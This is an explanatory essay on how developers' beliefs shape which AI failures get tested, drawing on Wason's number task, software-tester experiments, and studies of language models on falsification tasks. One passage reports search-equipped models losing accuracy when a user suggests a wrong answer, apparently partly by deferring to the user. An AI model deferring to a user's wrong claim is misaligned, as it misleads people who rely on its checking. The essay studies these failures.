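# How developers' beliefs bias which failures of AI systems get tested

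## Why every test suite reflects its author's expectations

Developers test AI systems, like other programs, to find faults before users do. They run the system on chosen inputs and check whether it responds as it should. But a system that takes requests in everyday language can meet far more situations than anyone could test, so its developers have to choose, and they tend to choose the variations they already expect to matter. The system can therefore pass many tests and still have faults its developers didn't expect.

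### The basic terms

*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) lists four parts of a test: an input, the program under test, its output, and an oracle, which is whatever decides if the output is acceptable. The paper's running example is a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. A tester enters 1900 and the function returns "false". To call that correct, the tester must know that 1900 was not a leap year. A stored answer can serve as the oracle here, but in other tests it may be a rule, a second program, or a language model acting as judge.

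A test suite is a fixed collection of inputs, each with a way to judge the response, and a benchmark is a suite that people run on many systems to compare their scores. "Evaluation" is a looser term for almost any organised attempt to measure what a system does. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, uses "automated evaluation" only for evaluations in which software, often another language model, grades the responses. The vocabulary has not settled. In August 2026 the US standards agency, NIST, was still using a draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), to ask the public how to define AI testing and evaluation.

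A red team is a group of people or programs that try to make a system misbehave. Its instructions can be as loose as "try to make the model do something bad", an example from *Application*, a textbook chapter on adversarial testing from Stanford AIMS Lab. They can also specify in advance the categories of attack, the number of attempts in each, their difficulty and the scoring rules.

Testers look for failure cases, which are inputs or sequences of inputs on which the system does something it should not. A blind spot is a class of failure cases that a team is unlikely to try because its members do not expect it to matter.

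### How a language model differs from ordinary code

The leap-year function takes a number and returns one of two values, always the same one for the same number. A tester can write its full specification, a statement of what it must and must not do, in one sentence. For most uses of a language model, nobody has a complete specification. Many different replies to an angry customer would be helpful, for example, and Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) point out in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that which replies are acceptable can depend on who is asking.

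A model may also give slightly different answers to the same prompt, even when developers set its "temperature", which controls how much chance enters its choice of words, to zero. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) attributes this to hardware arithmetic and to the way servers batch requests. A test can therefore pass on one run and fail on the next even if nobody has changed anything.

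A model's reply also depends on the earlier dialogue and the state of the surrounding system, so *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (2025) argues for testing sequences of behaviour as well as single calls. This matters most for agents, systems in which a model takes actions through software tools. Huo and colleagues note that an agent fixing a software issue often takes more than 40 steps, and that a wrong decision at step 7 may not show until step 50.

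### Why nobody can test everything

Suppose a tester describes each request by ten features, such as its tone, its language and its length, and allows each feature five values. The number of combinations is 5 multiplied by itself ten times:

5^10 = 9,765,625

At five seconds a test, running all of these single-message tests once would take about 565 days. There are 5^20, or roughly 95 trillion, possible conversations of two such messages.

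Testers can face too many possible inputs to try them all. In *STELLAR*, a paper on a testing program developed at BMW and the Technical University of Munich, Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) calculated that testing every combination of eight features with five values each would take a machine more than 20 days. They described requests to an in-car navigation assistant with 13 features, which gave 11,664,000 combinations. Each run of their program tried 1,000 tests, fewer than one for every ten thousand combinations.

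The count overstates the difficulty of finding faults that appear whenever two particular values meet. A tester can catch these by including every pair of values in at least one test, which takes only a few dozen well-chosen tests for ten features with five values each. But this approach relies on the belief that no fault needs three or more values to coincide, and it doesn't test features the tester left off the list. Sorokin and colleagues let a search program pick the combinations, but people still wrote down the features, the values and the rule for what counts as a failure.

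### The refund assistant

In an invented example of how this goes wrong, a shop uses a language model to handle refunds. A customer has paid $100, and under the specification the shop must never refund more than that. A few lines of ordinary code check each refund the model proposes and block any above $100.

The developers worry that a customer will talk the model into overpaying, so they write tests in which customers try. They vary the customer's tone, pretext and language (one is furious, another claims to be a manager, and a third writes in Portuguese), but each test contains only a single request, and all of them pass.

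The code compares each request with $100 but doesn't count earlier refunds. A customer who requests a $60 refund twice receives $120.

No test caught this because each test made only one refund request. If the refunds are r₁, r₂ and so on, the specification requires that r₁ + r₂ + … ≤ 100, but the code checks separately that r₁ ≤ 100 and that r₂ ≤ 100. With only one request the two conditions are identical, so the test gives the same verdict on the faulty code as on correct code. Even if the tests added ten features of wording, all 9,765,625 combinations would pass.

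The flaw is in the harness, the code around the model. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) measured how well developers test this layer in ten widely used agent systems. On average, the existing tests ran only 44% of the lines that depend on a model's output, with a range from 5% in one system to 93% in another. The researchers also added small artificial faults to those lines, and the tests caught about a third of them.

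Developers pay less attention to sequences of actions than to single actions. In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026) reviewed 157 open-source agent projects and found conventional tests in 87% of them. Only 5% had tests for jailbreaks, instructions hidden in web pages or files, or similar attacks, and tests of multi-step tool use were much less systematic than conventional ones. They warn that behaviours "ordinary in isolation" can become risky once a model's decisions connect them, which fits the two refunds. They could count only published tests, so some teams may test more than their repositories show.

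### Where a belief enters

The refund suite's authors went wrong at their first choice, which was what to vary. They pictured the opponent as a smooth talker, so they listed features of speech and left out the number of requests. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, Gaikwad (2026) makes the same point about safety benchmarks: if developers leave a harm out of the set they define, no human or automated attacker working inside that set can find it. In a current open-weight model, Gaikwad found harms that surfaced in non-English prompts and that English benchmarks missed.

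Even when the right feature is on the list, tests can miss a flaw if they use only ordinary values for it. Two requests of $10 each, for example, would have totaled $20 and left the flaw hidden. Programmers seem to stay close to their first idea. *How Developers Engineer Test Cases* (2021) recorded 13 professional developers thinking aloud while they wrote tests for small text-handling functions. All of them used short, simple inputs, and they tended to derive each new input from the last. One began with "A B C D" and went on to "Aa Bb Cc Dd" and "Ab aB AB". When the researchers surveyed 72 developers, about seven in ten said they reused inputs this way occasionally at most. Developers may not notice the habit, or small exercises may encourage it.

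The oracle can also reflect the tester's beliefs. A tester might send two requests of $60 but use an oracle that only confirms that no single payment exceeded $100. Both payments pass, and the tester records a success for a case that failed, because the oracle contains the same mistake as the code. In practice, seven of the 13 developers, when unsure what a function should return, accepted what it did return without checking the documentation. Mughal and Bilal explain that an oracle taken from the current code will catch later changes but not a bug that is already there. People also don't always agree on what a failure is. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) observes that one engineer's oracle may differ from another's, or from a user's. For example, a shop manager might regard $20 over the price as goodwill rather than a failure.

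Every test also assumes an environment. The refund tests each begin with a new customer who has no history, which sensibly keeps them independent and so easier to repeat and debug. But the flaw matters only when the customer has a history, so these tests miss it. Vakali and Tantalaki (2024) describe a similar problem in computer vision in *Rolling in the deep of cognitive and AI biases*. If developers train a smile detector on too few Asian faces and then test it on a collection with the same gap, nobody will notice that it works badly for Asian people. They connect unrepresentative samples to availability, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. They argue about how such choices arise but do not measure how often they do.

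Finally, someone has to decide when to stop testing. Six of the 13 developers looked at code coverage, the share of the program that their tests had run, and only three went back through the documentation to see what they had missed. The refund team would have found coverage reassuring, because one request for $60 and one for $150 exercise both outcomes of the comparison and give that line 100% coverage. For agents, according to Huo and colleagues, there is no accepted standard for how much testing is enough, and practitioners choose edge cases by intuition. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticises red-team exercises that end as soon as harmful content appears, before anyone has learned what a user could do with it.

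Statistics can help developers decide when to stop testing. If a failure occurs in one request out of 10,000, then 1,000 independent tests will miss it about nine times in ten. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result should change anyone's opinion, and concludes that current benchmarks are adequate for frequent harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. This reasoning assumes that each test has some chance of hitting the failure. The tests in the refund suite have none, and adding more of the same kind would not change that.

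### When belief is not the reason

Tests can be missing for reasons other than developers' blind spots. Some cost too much, and others are illegal because they would require producing prohibited material or attacking another company's live service. Deadlines cut testing short, and a team rewarded for launching has little incentive to look for reasons to wait. Huo and colleagues mention that only 7–8% of tests in open-source agent projects address matters such as security, speed or recovery from faults, which they attribute to practical obstacles, including a lack of realistic environments and of tools for simulating breakdowns.

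Two of the 13 developers thought of testing extreme values and decided against it. One preferred to wait and see whether the problem arose in production, and the other would have written the test only for a critical part of the system. Neither had overlooked the case, but their decisions still depended on what they believed. A rational tester writes a test when the chance of a fault, multiplied by the harm it would do, outweighs the effort of testing for it. Testers may know how much effort a test takes, but they have to estimate the chance of a fault, and those who estimate it too low will skip the test and sincerely call it a matter of priorities.

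Counting the missing tests cannot show whether developers left them out because they were hard to set up or because they didn't think of them. Xiong and colleagues found the largest gaps where inputs are open-ended or conditions keep changing. Tests are hardest to set up in those cases, and developers may also find it hardest to imagine what could happen. When the researchers built a tool that constructs the necessary set-ups automatically, it found 122 bugs in the systems they studied, 88 of them previously unknown. The effort of setting up tests therefore probably explains part of the gap, but the tool's results don't settle the question, because it changed which cases were tried as well as how much effort they took.

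Researchers could get better evidence by changing one thing at a time. They could give testers more hours and ready-made environments but no new information. If the testers then cover the missing cases, a lack of resources was the obstacle. Or they could keep resources fixed and tell half the testers about a failure in a similar product. If only that half tests for it, the others had the resources to do so but didn't expect the failure. The simplest method is to ask testers, before they start, to list every way they think the system could fail and how likely each one is. A failure that nobody listed suggests a blind spot, whereas one that someone listed but didn't test for suggests limited resources, legal constraints, pressure, or a low estimate of its likelihood, which the list would show.

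In the refund example, effort is a poor explanation for the missing test. Testing a second request takes a few seconds, no longer than a test in another language, and no law forbids it. The remaining explanations are the developers' beliefs or possibly a testing tool that wipes the customer's record between tests by default, so that the system handles a second request with no record of the first. A list of possible overpayments, written by the developers before they learned of the flaw, would show which explanation is right.

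## Why people test the cases they already expect

The refund developers tried only the requests they thought might cause an overpayment. Psychologists have studied this habit since 1960, often with a number game where it is easy to see which tests would have helped.

### Wason's number task

Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule and asked them to discover it. The students wrote down other triples (sets of three numbers), with a reason for each, and after each one the experimenter said whether it fitted. They were to announce the rule only when highly confident, and if they were wrong they carried on, for up to 45 minutes in all.

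The rule was "three numbers in increasing order", but most students first guessed a narrower one. One 19-year-old tried 8-10-12, 14-16-18, 20-22-24 and 1-3-5. All four fitted the rule, and she announced that each number was two more than the one before. When the experimenter told her this was wrong, she tried 2-6-10 and 1-50-99 and announced that the middle number was the average of the other two. She made two more wrong announcements, both of which also meant that the gaps were equal. Then she tried 1-4-9 and got the answer, after 17 minutes.

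Her first four tests couldn't have revealed her mistake, because any three numbers that go up in twos also fit the real rule, which is that the numbers go up. She needed a triple that broke her rule but fitted the real one, such as 1-4-9. A triple like 6-4-2 wouldn't have helped either, because it breaks both rules and the experimenter would have said no, as she expected.

Six students announced the right rule on their first try, 22 announced a wrong one, and one never announced a rule. By the end, 21 had found the rule. Wason compared each reason a student gave with the triple beside it and all later triples, and counted how many were compatible with the reason and how many were not. The six who were right on their first try averaged 1.79 incompatible tests for each compatible one. The 22 who were wrong averaged 0.24, and 15 of them made no incompatible tests before announcing. The 22 also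 stopped sooner, after an average of 3.7 triples, compared with 8 for the six who were right.

A weakness of the ratio is that it rises when a student simply changes her mind. One of the successful six explained 8-10-12 as even numbers increasing by two, and then 2-6-10 as even numbers increasing by four. 2-6-10 fits the second explanation but not the first, so it counts as incompatible even if she was only trying out a new idea. The figures show that the successful students tried more varied numbers, but not that they set out to prove themselves wrong.

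Wason also considered whether students failed because they knew number-series puzzles, which have one correct continuation, and so assumed that only one rule could fit 2, 4, 6. Of the thirteen students who announced exactly one wrong rule, ten got it right at the next attempt, so hearing that they were wrong was often enough to correct them. But Wason pointed out that outside the laboratory, no authority tells people when they are wrong. Developers may have to wait for a user to tell them.

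### Which tests can refute a guess

In *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, Klayman and Ha (1987) argued that the students were using positive testing, a general habit that works well in many situations but badly in this one. In a positive test, the tester tries a case they expect to have the property in question. In a negative test, they try one they expect to lack it.

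Let H be the set of cases that fit the tester's guess, and T the set of cases that truly have the property. The overlap between H and T determines which tests can refute the guess. In the table, the guess is always "increasing by two", and only the true rule changes.

| Position of H | True rule | Can a test inside H refute the guess? | Can a test outside H refute it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| H inside T | increasing numbers | No | Yes: 2-4-7 fits the true rule |
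| H overlapping T | three even numbers | Yes: 1-3-5 does not fit | Yes: 4-6-2 fits |
| H surrounding T | consecutive even numbers | Yes: 1-3-5 does not fit | No |

When the guess H lies inside T, the set of cases that have the property, a positive test always gives the answer the tester expects. Negative tests are the uninformative ones when H surrounds T, because every case outside H lacks the property. The common advice to "try to prove yourself wrong" is ambiguous, since it can mean trying cases that don't fit the guess or trying the cases most likely to refute it. These are the same cases in Wason's task, but a tester whose guess is too broad can refute it only with cases that fit it. Testers usually don't know in advance whether their guess is too broad or too narrow.

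The same sets describe the search for failures if T is the set of situations in which a system fails and H is the set in which its developers expect it to fail. Suppose the shop from the refund example learns that a furious customer asked for $60 twice and received $120. The developers guess that anger confuses the model, so they simulate a hundred furious customers who ask twice, and all of them receive too much money. The guess looks well supported, so the shop starts sending angry customers to a human. But a calm customer who asks twice still receives $120, because T contains every series of requests that adds up to more than $100. The developers would not discover this by simulating more angry customers.

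In the original refund suite, H was the set of smooth talkers making a single request, and it did not overlap with T. Klayman and Ha point out that any positive test refutes the guess when the two sets don't overlap, and the tests did refute the idea that smooth talk alone would get a customer too much money. The developers then mistakenly took the passing tests as evidence about all the situations they hadn't tried. The students in the number task had to describe all of T, which gave them a reason to look beyond their first idea, but a developer whose tests all pass may see no reason to continue.

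### When it pays to test the expected cases

Klayman and Ha also defend positive testing, which here means testing the requests that developers expect to fail. Suppose a system can receive 10,000 different requests and fails on 100 of them. Its developers suspect 100 requests, of which 60 fail and 40 are harmless. The other 40 failures are among the 9,900 requests they don't suspect. Testing a random suspected request therefore has a 60% chance of finding a failure, compared with about 0.4% for a random request outside that group.

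A random test inside H has a 40% chance of showing that the guess is wrong. A random test outside H has a chance of 40 in 9,900, or about 0.4%. The numbers of errors are equal, but the ones outside are scattered over a much larger area. In general, if H and T are the same size and p is the share of all cases that lie in T, then

(chance that a positive test refutes the guess) ÷ (chance that a negative test refutes it) = (1 − p) / p

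With p = 0.01 this comes to 99. Positive tests have the advantage whenever fewer than half of all cases have the property, and Klayman and Ha argue that most things people investigate, such as diseases, are rarer than that. Positive tests also find actual failures much faster in this example, in 60 of 100 tests compared with 4 of 1,000 for negative tests, so a red team with only an afternoon should start with the failures it suspects.

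Even so, no number of tests inside H will find the 40 failures outside it. The calculation also assumes that H is about as large as T, and in the number task it was far smaller. The numbers from 1 to 100 make a million possible triples, of which 161,700 are increasing and only 96 go up in twos. A student who chose triples at random would have refuted "increasing by two" after about six tries on average. If developers suspect only a small part of a system's failures, they too might do better by choosing tests at random, but they couldn't learn this from tests within that part.

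The choice of which cases to test should also depend on which error is worse. In Klayman and Ha's examples, an employer who most wants to avoid hiring someone incompetent should check the applicants who looked good. With a dangerous infectious disease, doctors should re-examine the people they believed healthy, since missing a case is worse than treating someone needlessly. Developers who fear a rare but disastrous failure likewise have more reason to test what they believe is safe.

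Developers can discover more easily that a guess is too narrow by checking whether it covers known failures. In the worked case, 40 of the 100 true failures lie outside H, so a failure picked at random has a 40% chance of exposing the gap. That is about a hundred times the chance for a random request from outside H. But the failures need to come from a source other than the developers' own tests, because if the developers tested only inside H, every failure they found will fit their guess. Users' complaints are more useful because users choose their requests without knowing what the developers suspect.

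### Giving people two rules to find

Psychologists found that they could help people do better on the number task without stopping them from using positive testing. Klayman and Ha describe a version, published by Ryan Tweney and colleagues in 1980, in which the experimenter labels each triple "DAX" or "MED" instead of saying whether it fits, and participants have to discover the rule for both. DAX triples are the increasing ones and MED triples are all the others, so the labels give participants the same information as before. Yet *Dual-goal facilitation in Wason's 2–4–6 task* (Gale and Ball, 2006) puts typical success at about 20% in the standard version and over 60% in this one.

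Tweney's participants made even fewer negative tests than usual. They treated DAX and MED as two separate guesses and ran positive tests of each. Someone who thinks that DAX means "going up in twos" will probably think that MED covers triples with other gaps, and may try 1-4-9 as an example of MED. The experimenter answers "DAX", which disproves both guesses. The same triple finally helped the 19-year-old, but here the participant tries it to confirm a guess about MED.

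The labels might have explained the improvement, since people might take more interest in something called MED than in something that "does not fit". Gale and Ball gave some participants two rules to find but kept the labels "fits" and "does not fit". Success still rose, which suggests that having two rules matters more than what they are called. Psychologists have since disputed whether the two rules must be exact opposites, and some attribute the improvement to the more varied triples that people try when they have two goals.

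A testing team could borrow the idea by writing down a rule for the cases it considers safe and then testing examples that fit it. The refund developers might have written "a polite customer who asks for small amounts never gets too much". Testing that rule with a few polite customers could have led them to one who asks twice. This is only a plausible use of the method, because participants in these experiments were looking for number rules, not testing software.

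Another aid, from 2023 work by Erika Branchini and colleagues, is to "think in opposites". The person picks one feature of the example and builds a triple with the opposite feature. Since 2, 4, 6 are even and evenly spaced, the person could try odd numbers or uneven gaps. If the new triple still fits the rule, that feature probably isn't part of it.

### Language models in the same game

Developers increasingly use language models to help with testing, so it matters whether the models show the same bias. Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave them a longer version of the number task in *Failing to Falsify*. The model starts with a triple of whole numbers between −99 and 100 that fits a hidden rule. In each of 45 rounds, it guesses the rule, proposes a new triple and is told whether that triple fits. Unlike Wason's students, it is never told whether its guess is right.

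The researchers chose starting triples that fit four rules at once, any of which could be the hidden rule. For example, the numbers in −9, 55, −71 are all odd, the middle one is the largest, the signs are mixed, and at least one number is a multiple of 3. The final test used four such groups of rules, with five starting triples for each group. Four groups, five triples per group and four possible hidden rules per triple make 80 games. None of these groups appeared in the data for the training experiments described below.

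Jhaveri and colleagues tested eight models in eleven set-ups. Three sizes of Qwen3 played both with and without "thinking", in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The other models were Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B, a Llama model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Much stronger models have appeared since. With the plain instructions, success ranged from 6% for the smallest Qwen3 without thinking to 73% for Gemini. All eleven set-ups made more compatible tests than incompatible ones, with ratios of incompatible to compatible tests between 0.14 and 0.72. These ratios aren't directly comparable with Wason's, because Jhaveri and colleagues checked each triple only against the model's latest guess. GPT-4o solved nine of its 80 games, all with its first guess, before it had tested anything. It solved none of the others in 45 rounds of testing.

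The researchers then rewrote the instructions using the two aids from human psychology. One version asked for a DAX rule and a MED rule, and the other told the model to think in opposites. They report that average success rose from 42% to 56%, which matches the results for the six set-ups with thinking. Across all eleven set-ups, the results average out to a rise from about 32% to 39%. In models without thinking, the opposites prompt raised success by about six percentage points, while the DAX/MED prompt lowered it by about the same amount.

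Thinking helped in a different way. When the researchers switched it on in the largest Qwen3, success rose from 33% to 41%, but the ratio of incompatible to compatible tests fell from 0.50 to 0.14. In the two smaller sizes, success also rose and the ratio also fell. With thinking on, these models chose more confirmatory tests but solved more games, presumably because they made better guesses from the answers they got. A developer therefore can't assume that a model that reasons better will also choose less confirmatory tests.

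Set-ups with higher ratios tended to solve more games, and in the thinking models the prompts raised both the ratio and the number of games solved. But the prompts may also have helped in other ways. With the DAX/MED instructions, for instance, the smallest Qwen3 wrote about twice as much per turn, and the extra reasoning could explain part of its gain.

Training can preserve the better habits without the prompt. Jhaveri and colleagues trained the largest Qwen3 on tests it had proposed while following the opposites prompt. It then solved 64% of the games with the plain instructions, up from 41%. On a different puzzle, which involved working out which objects switch on a machine, its success rate rose from 57% to 77%. The smallest Qwen3 showed no clear improvement on that puzzle after the same training.

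The ratio counts every compatible test as a sign of bias, although Klayman and Ha showed that such a test can refute a guess that is too broad. *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) deals with this by using games in which the first guess would usually be too narrow. For instance, a model might see three kinds of vertebrate when the hidden rule is "animals". Among the 12 mostly newer models tested, those that made more positive tests solved fewer games. GPT-5.2-Chat did best, solving 75% of its games with only 27% of its tests positive. In models without reasoning, 66% to 82% of tests were positive, and none of these models solved more than 41% of its games.

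Here the stronger reasoning models did test in a less confirmatory way. This seems to contradict the Qwen3 result, but the two studies made different comparisons. Jhaveri and colleagues switched thinking on and off within the same model, so little else changed, whereas Bertolazzi and colleagues compared models that also differ in size and training. Thinking by itself may do little to improve the choice of tests, and something else in the newer models may explain the improvement.

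Besides choosing poor tests, GPT-5.2-Chat lost games because it looked at the wrong kind of feature, as the refund developers did with their list of tones and languages. The real rules were all about meaning, but in 92% of the games it lost, it had at some point guessed a rule about the words themselves, such as their first letter or number of vowels.

Some of the most recent models still do worse when the user suggests a wrong answer. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, gave models questions about invented people and events and a small collection of documents to search. In some trials, the user added a wrong answer and asked the model to check it. Accuracy then fell by 42 and 43.5 percentage points in two GPT-5.6 models, mostly because their searches no longer returned the documents that contradicted the user. Xiao and Yu detected no effect in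 Claude Opus 5 or Claude Sonnet 5. Part of the GPT-5.6 result may come from the search tool, which matches keywords, so a query containing the wrong name returns documents that mention it. The models may also have been deferring to the user.

Xiao and Yu also told the models to search for evidence against their leading hypothesis. GLM-5 became 30 points more accurate, while MiniMax M2.5 opened contrary documents more often but became 10.5 points less accurate.

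## What experiments with software testers found

Unlike Wason's students, who had to discover a rule, software testers usually begin with a written specification. In experiments since the early 1990s, they have mostly tested what it mentions. It is less clear whether this is a bias, since checking the specification is also part of their job.

### Tests that confirm and tests that challenge

*Why Software Testing Is Sometimes Ineffective* (Teasley, Leventhal and colleagues, 1994) reports two experiments in which software testers with varying expertise tended to test only the functions that the specification described. *Positive test bias in software testing among professionals* (Leventhal, Teasley and colleagues, 2005), a review that first appeared in 1993, reports a ratio of about four to one between tests meant to show that the program works and tests that challenge it.

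The group classified tests using equivalence classes, which are sets of inputs that a program should treat alike. For example, if a program accepts ages from 18 to 65, those ages form one valid class, and the ages below 18 and above 65 form two invalid ones. A test was positive if its input came from a valid class and negative if it came from an invalid one.

A ratio of four positive tests to one negative test would be lopsided for the age program, because testing each class once takes one positive test and two negative ones. The same ratio might be reasonable for a program with many functions and few ways to misuse them. The ratio therefore means little unless we know how many tests of each kind were possible.

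*Analyses of factors related to positive test bias in software testing* (Leventhal, Teasley and Rohlman, 1994) compared three versions of a program's specification. The shortest only sketched the program's features, a fuller one explained what the program did with valid inputs, and the fullest also covered invalid inputs. Positive tests dominated in every condition, though somewhat less when specifications were fuller or testers were more expert. Only one of Teasley's two experiments showed a benefit from fuller specifications. Even where fuller specifications help, testers may not be thinking differently, because a tester who simply works through a specification that lists invalid inputs will write more negative tests.

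In a second study, testers talked aloud as they worked, and they based their guesses about the program largely on the specification. According to the 1993 review, skilled computer scientists without a specification made one up and still wrote mostly positive tests. The review's title refers to professionals, but the advanced testers in the 1994 experiments were final-year and graduate computer science students.

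### The Oulu experiment

In 2015, researchers at the University of Oulu in Finland asked 43 master's students to design tests for MusicFone, an application that recommends musicians, lists their concerts and plans a trip to the concerts. The students worked on paper from a specification and a screenshot and did not run their tests.

The researchers called a test case consistent if it checked something stated in the specification, and inconsistent if it checked something the specification didn't cover. If a specification states that a phone-number field rejects letters, typing letters into it is a consistent test, even though letters are invalid input. If a specification mentions only digits, testing whether the field accepts a plus sign is an inconsistent test. One MusicFone student wrote an inconsistent test that checked what happens to the travel plan when the user moves to another place.

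The students wrote 385 test cases. The researchers discarded 14 that were wrong, repeated or in conflict with the specification, including all three by one student, which left 371 from 42 students, or about nine each. Consistent cases far outnumbered inconsistent ones, with an effect size r of about 0.6, where 0.5 counts as large. Some students wrote no inconsistent cases, although their teachers had encouraged them in every lecture to think of some.

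The researchers had also listed every test they could think of, 18 consistent and 37 inconsistent. The students came up with 13 valid inconsistent cases that were not on this list, but no new consistent ones. The researchers had therefore missed about a quarter of the 50 inconsistent cases on the final list, even though they knew what kind of case they were looking for.

They used the list to calculate a bias score for each student:

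z = (consistent cases written ÷ 18) − (inconsistent cases written ÷ 50)

All 42 students scored above zero, which the researchers took as a sign of bias. But a student who wrote five consistent and five inconsistent cases would score 5/18 − 5/50, or about 0.18, and also count as biased. To score zero, a student needed almost three inconsistent cases for each consistent one. Nobody can list everything a specification leaves out, and each addition to the list of inconsistent cases raises the score of any student who wrote at least one of them. The plain count of test cases is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the length of the list.

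### Time pressure

The Oulu researchers also tested whether time pressure makes testers more confirmatory. They gave half the students 30 minutes with repeated reminders of the time, and the other half 60 minutes without reminders. Pilot testers had needed about 45 minutes. The hurried students rated the time pressure at a median of 83 out of 100, compared with 55 in the other group.

The hurried group wrote 174 valid test cases, and the group with twice as long wrote 197. Of the 23 extra cases, 21 were consistent, so the group with more time mostly wrote more of the same kind of test. The researchers detected no effect of time pressure on the mix of tests, and the students with more time had slightly higher bias scores on average. This suggests that lack of time was not the main reason for the missing cases in this experiment. The application was unfamiliar and fairly complex, so even an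 hour may have been too short for some students, although six of the 21 who had an hour finished early.

In *Confirmation bias and time pressure*, Salman, Turhan and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment three times and analysed the results together with those from Oulu. Testers again favoured consistent cases, but this time the combined data showed that time pressure significantly increased the bias.

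The Oulu experiment, with 21 students in each group, may have been too small to detect a modest effect, as its researchers had warned. But its result leaned slightly in the opposite direction, so the later experiments must have given clearer evidence of an effect. Results also differed between sites, and none of the site characteristics the researchers examined explained why. The combined result makes it likely that hurry increases the bias on average, but a manager can't use it to predict how much a particular team would improve with more time.

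In *What Leads to a Confirmatory or Disconfirmatory Behavior of Software Testers?* (Salman, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2022), interviews with twelve working testers also identified time pressure as a reason for confirmatory testing and experience as a reason for disconfirmatory testing. The interviews record what testers believe about their own habits, which may differ from what they do.

### Is it a bias to follow the specification?

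The 1994 studies classified a test by whether its input was valid, while the Oulu researchers classified it by whether the specification covered it. The two methods can classify the same test in opposite ways, as with these tests of the refund assistant, which must never refund more than $100 in total.

| Test | Valid or invalid input (1994 studies) | Stated or left unsaid (Oulu) |
|---|---|---|
| One request for $60 | Positive | Consistent |
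| One request for $150 | Negative | Consistent |
| Two requests for $60 | Negative | Consistent |
| One request for $60, just after the customer changes email address | Positive | Inconsistent |
| One request for minus $20 | Negative | Inconsistent |

Two requests for $60 would have exposed the flaw. That test is consistent, because the specification limits the total. The refund developers could have tested only what the specification covers and still missed it. Counting inconsistent cases therefore cannot reveal every blind spot, since some involve behavior the specification covers.

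A tester could also object that their job is to test against the specification, because the customer wants to know whether the requested behaviour works. The specification also defines what counts as a correct result. For behaviour it doesn't cover, the tester has to guess what the program should do, and a developer can dismiss a failed test by saying that nobody asked for that behaviour.

The Oulu researchers accept part of this objection. They write that if a specification covers everything a program must and must not do, there is no harm in confirming that the program meets it. But they are concerned that specifications in industry are rarely complete, especially for large systems, so testers who keep to them leave important behaviour unchecked.

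The counts also don't record what testers expected, which is how Klayman and Ha defined a positive test. Someone who suspects that the phone field accepts letters, and types some in to prove it, is trying to break the program. By the Oulu definition this is still a consistent test, which the researchers would count as confirmatory. To find out whether testers are looking for confirmation, researchers would need to ask them to predict each result before running the test.

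The experiments therefore give good evidence of where testers look, but weaker evidence of why. If testers check only the behaviour that the specification describes, diligent and biased testers alike will miss faults in behaviour it leaves out.

### How many faults the neglected tests find

Čaušević, Shukla and colleagues (2013), in *Effects of Negative Testing on TDD*, tried to measure what testers lose by neglecting negative tests. They used "negative" roughly as the Oulu researchers used "inconsistent". They randomly assigned volunteers from the Indian software company Infosys to three groups. The first practised test-driven development, in which a programmer writes each test before the code that should pass it. The second did the same with added negative testing, and the third wrote tests after the code.

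Negative tests made up 29% of all tests but revealed 71% of the defects that the tests found. The average negative test was therefore about six times as productive as the average positive one:

(71 ÷ 29) ÷ (29 ÷ 71) ≈ 6

Since one of the three groups had instructions to write negative tests, developers left to themselves would probably write fewer than 29%.

In a follow-up, *TDDHQ*, Čaušević, Punnekkat and Sundmark had 22 master's students write and test a program that keeps score in bowling. Nearly half of the tests (211 of 451) were negative, far from the four-to-one ratio of the older studies. The researchers told one group to divide inputs into equivalence classes, but both groups wrote about the same share of negative tests, so the instruction doesn't explain the difference from the older studies. Bowling may make it easy to think of illegal inputs, such as a throw that knocks down eleven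 pins.

The researchers also compared the tests by running them on other students' programs. Negative tests detected 1,268 defects, about 6.0 per test, and positive tests detected 355, about 1.5 per test. But if many students forgot the same check, a single test could detect a defect in each of their programs. When the specification didn't cover a case, what counted as a defect could also depend on how the test writer thought the program should behave.

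The students had also written their code to pass their own tests, many of them positive. They had therefore probably already removed many of the faults that positive tests find, which left more for the negative tests to find. A team that wrote only negative tests shouldn't expect to find six times as many faults, because it would miss those its positive tests had been catching. The researchers suggest that test-driven development itself encourages positive tests, since programmers write each test to guide them towards the next piece of working code.

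In *Empirical Analysis of Factors Affecting Confirmation Bias Levels of Software Engineers* (2015), Calikli and Bener measured bias in the engineers themselves rather than in their tests. They gave the engineers Wason's number task and 15 written questions based on another of his reasoning puzzles, then combined the results into a bias score. They report that in their earlier studies, developers with higher bias scores tended to produce code with more defects for its size. More defects also survived until release in modules tested by people with high scores.

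These are correlations, and other causes could explain them. People who reason less carefully may do badly on the puzzles and also write worse code, whatever tests they choose. A company's habits may also affect both puzzle scores and code quality. In one comparison of three project groups, the two with better bias scores also routinely wrote negative tests. *Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering* (2017), a survey of the research, states that confirmation bias in testing "increases production defects", but Calikli and Bener's correlations can't support that causal claim. To test it, researchers would have to reduce the bias in some randomly chosen teams and compare the defects that reach users.

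### What experience changes

Calikli and Bener found that engineers with training in logical reasoning had lower bias scores, but that years of experience made no detectable difference. They cite Teasley's work as evidence that experienced testers are as prone to confirmation bias as novices, although Teasley and colleagues reported that expertise reduced it somewhat. The two research teams measured different things. Years of testing may teach people which inputs tend to break programs without changing how they approach a number puzzle.

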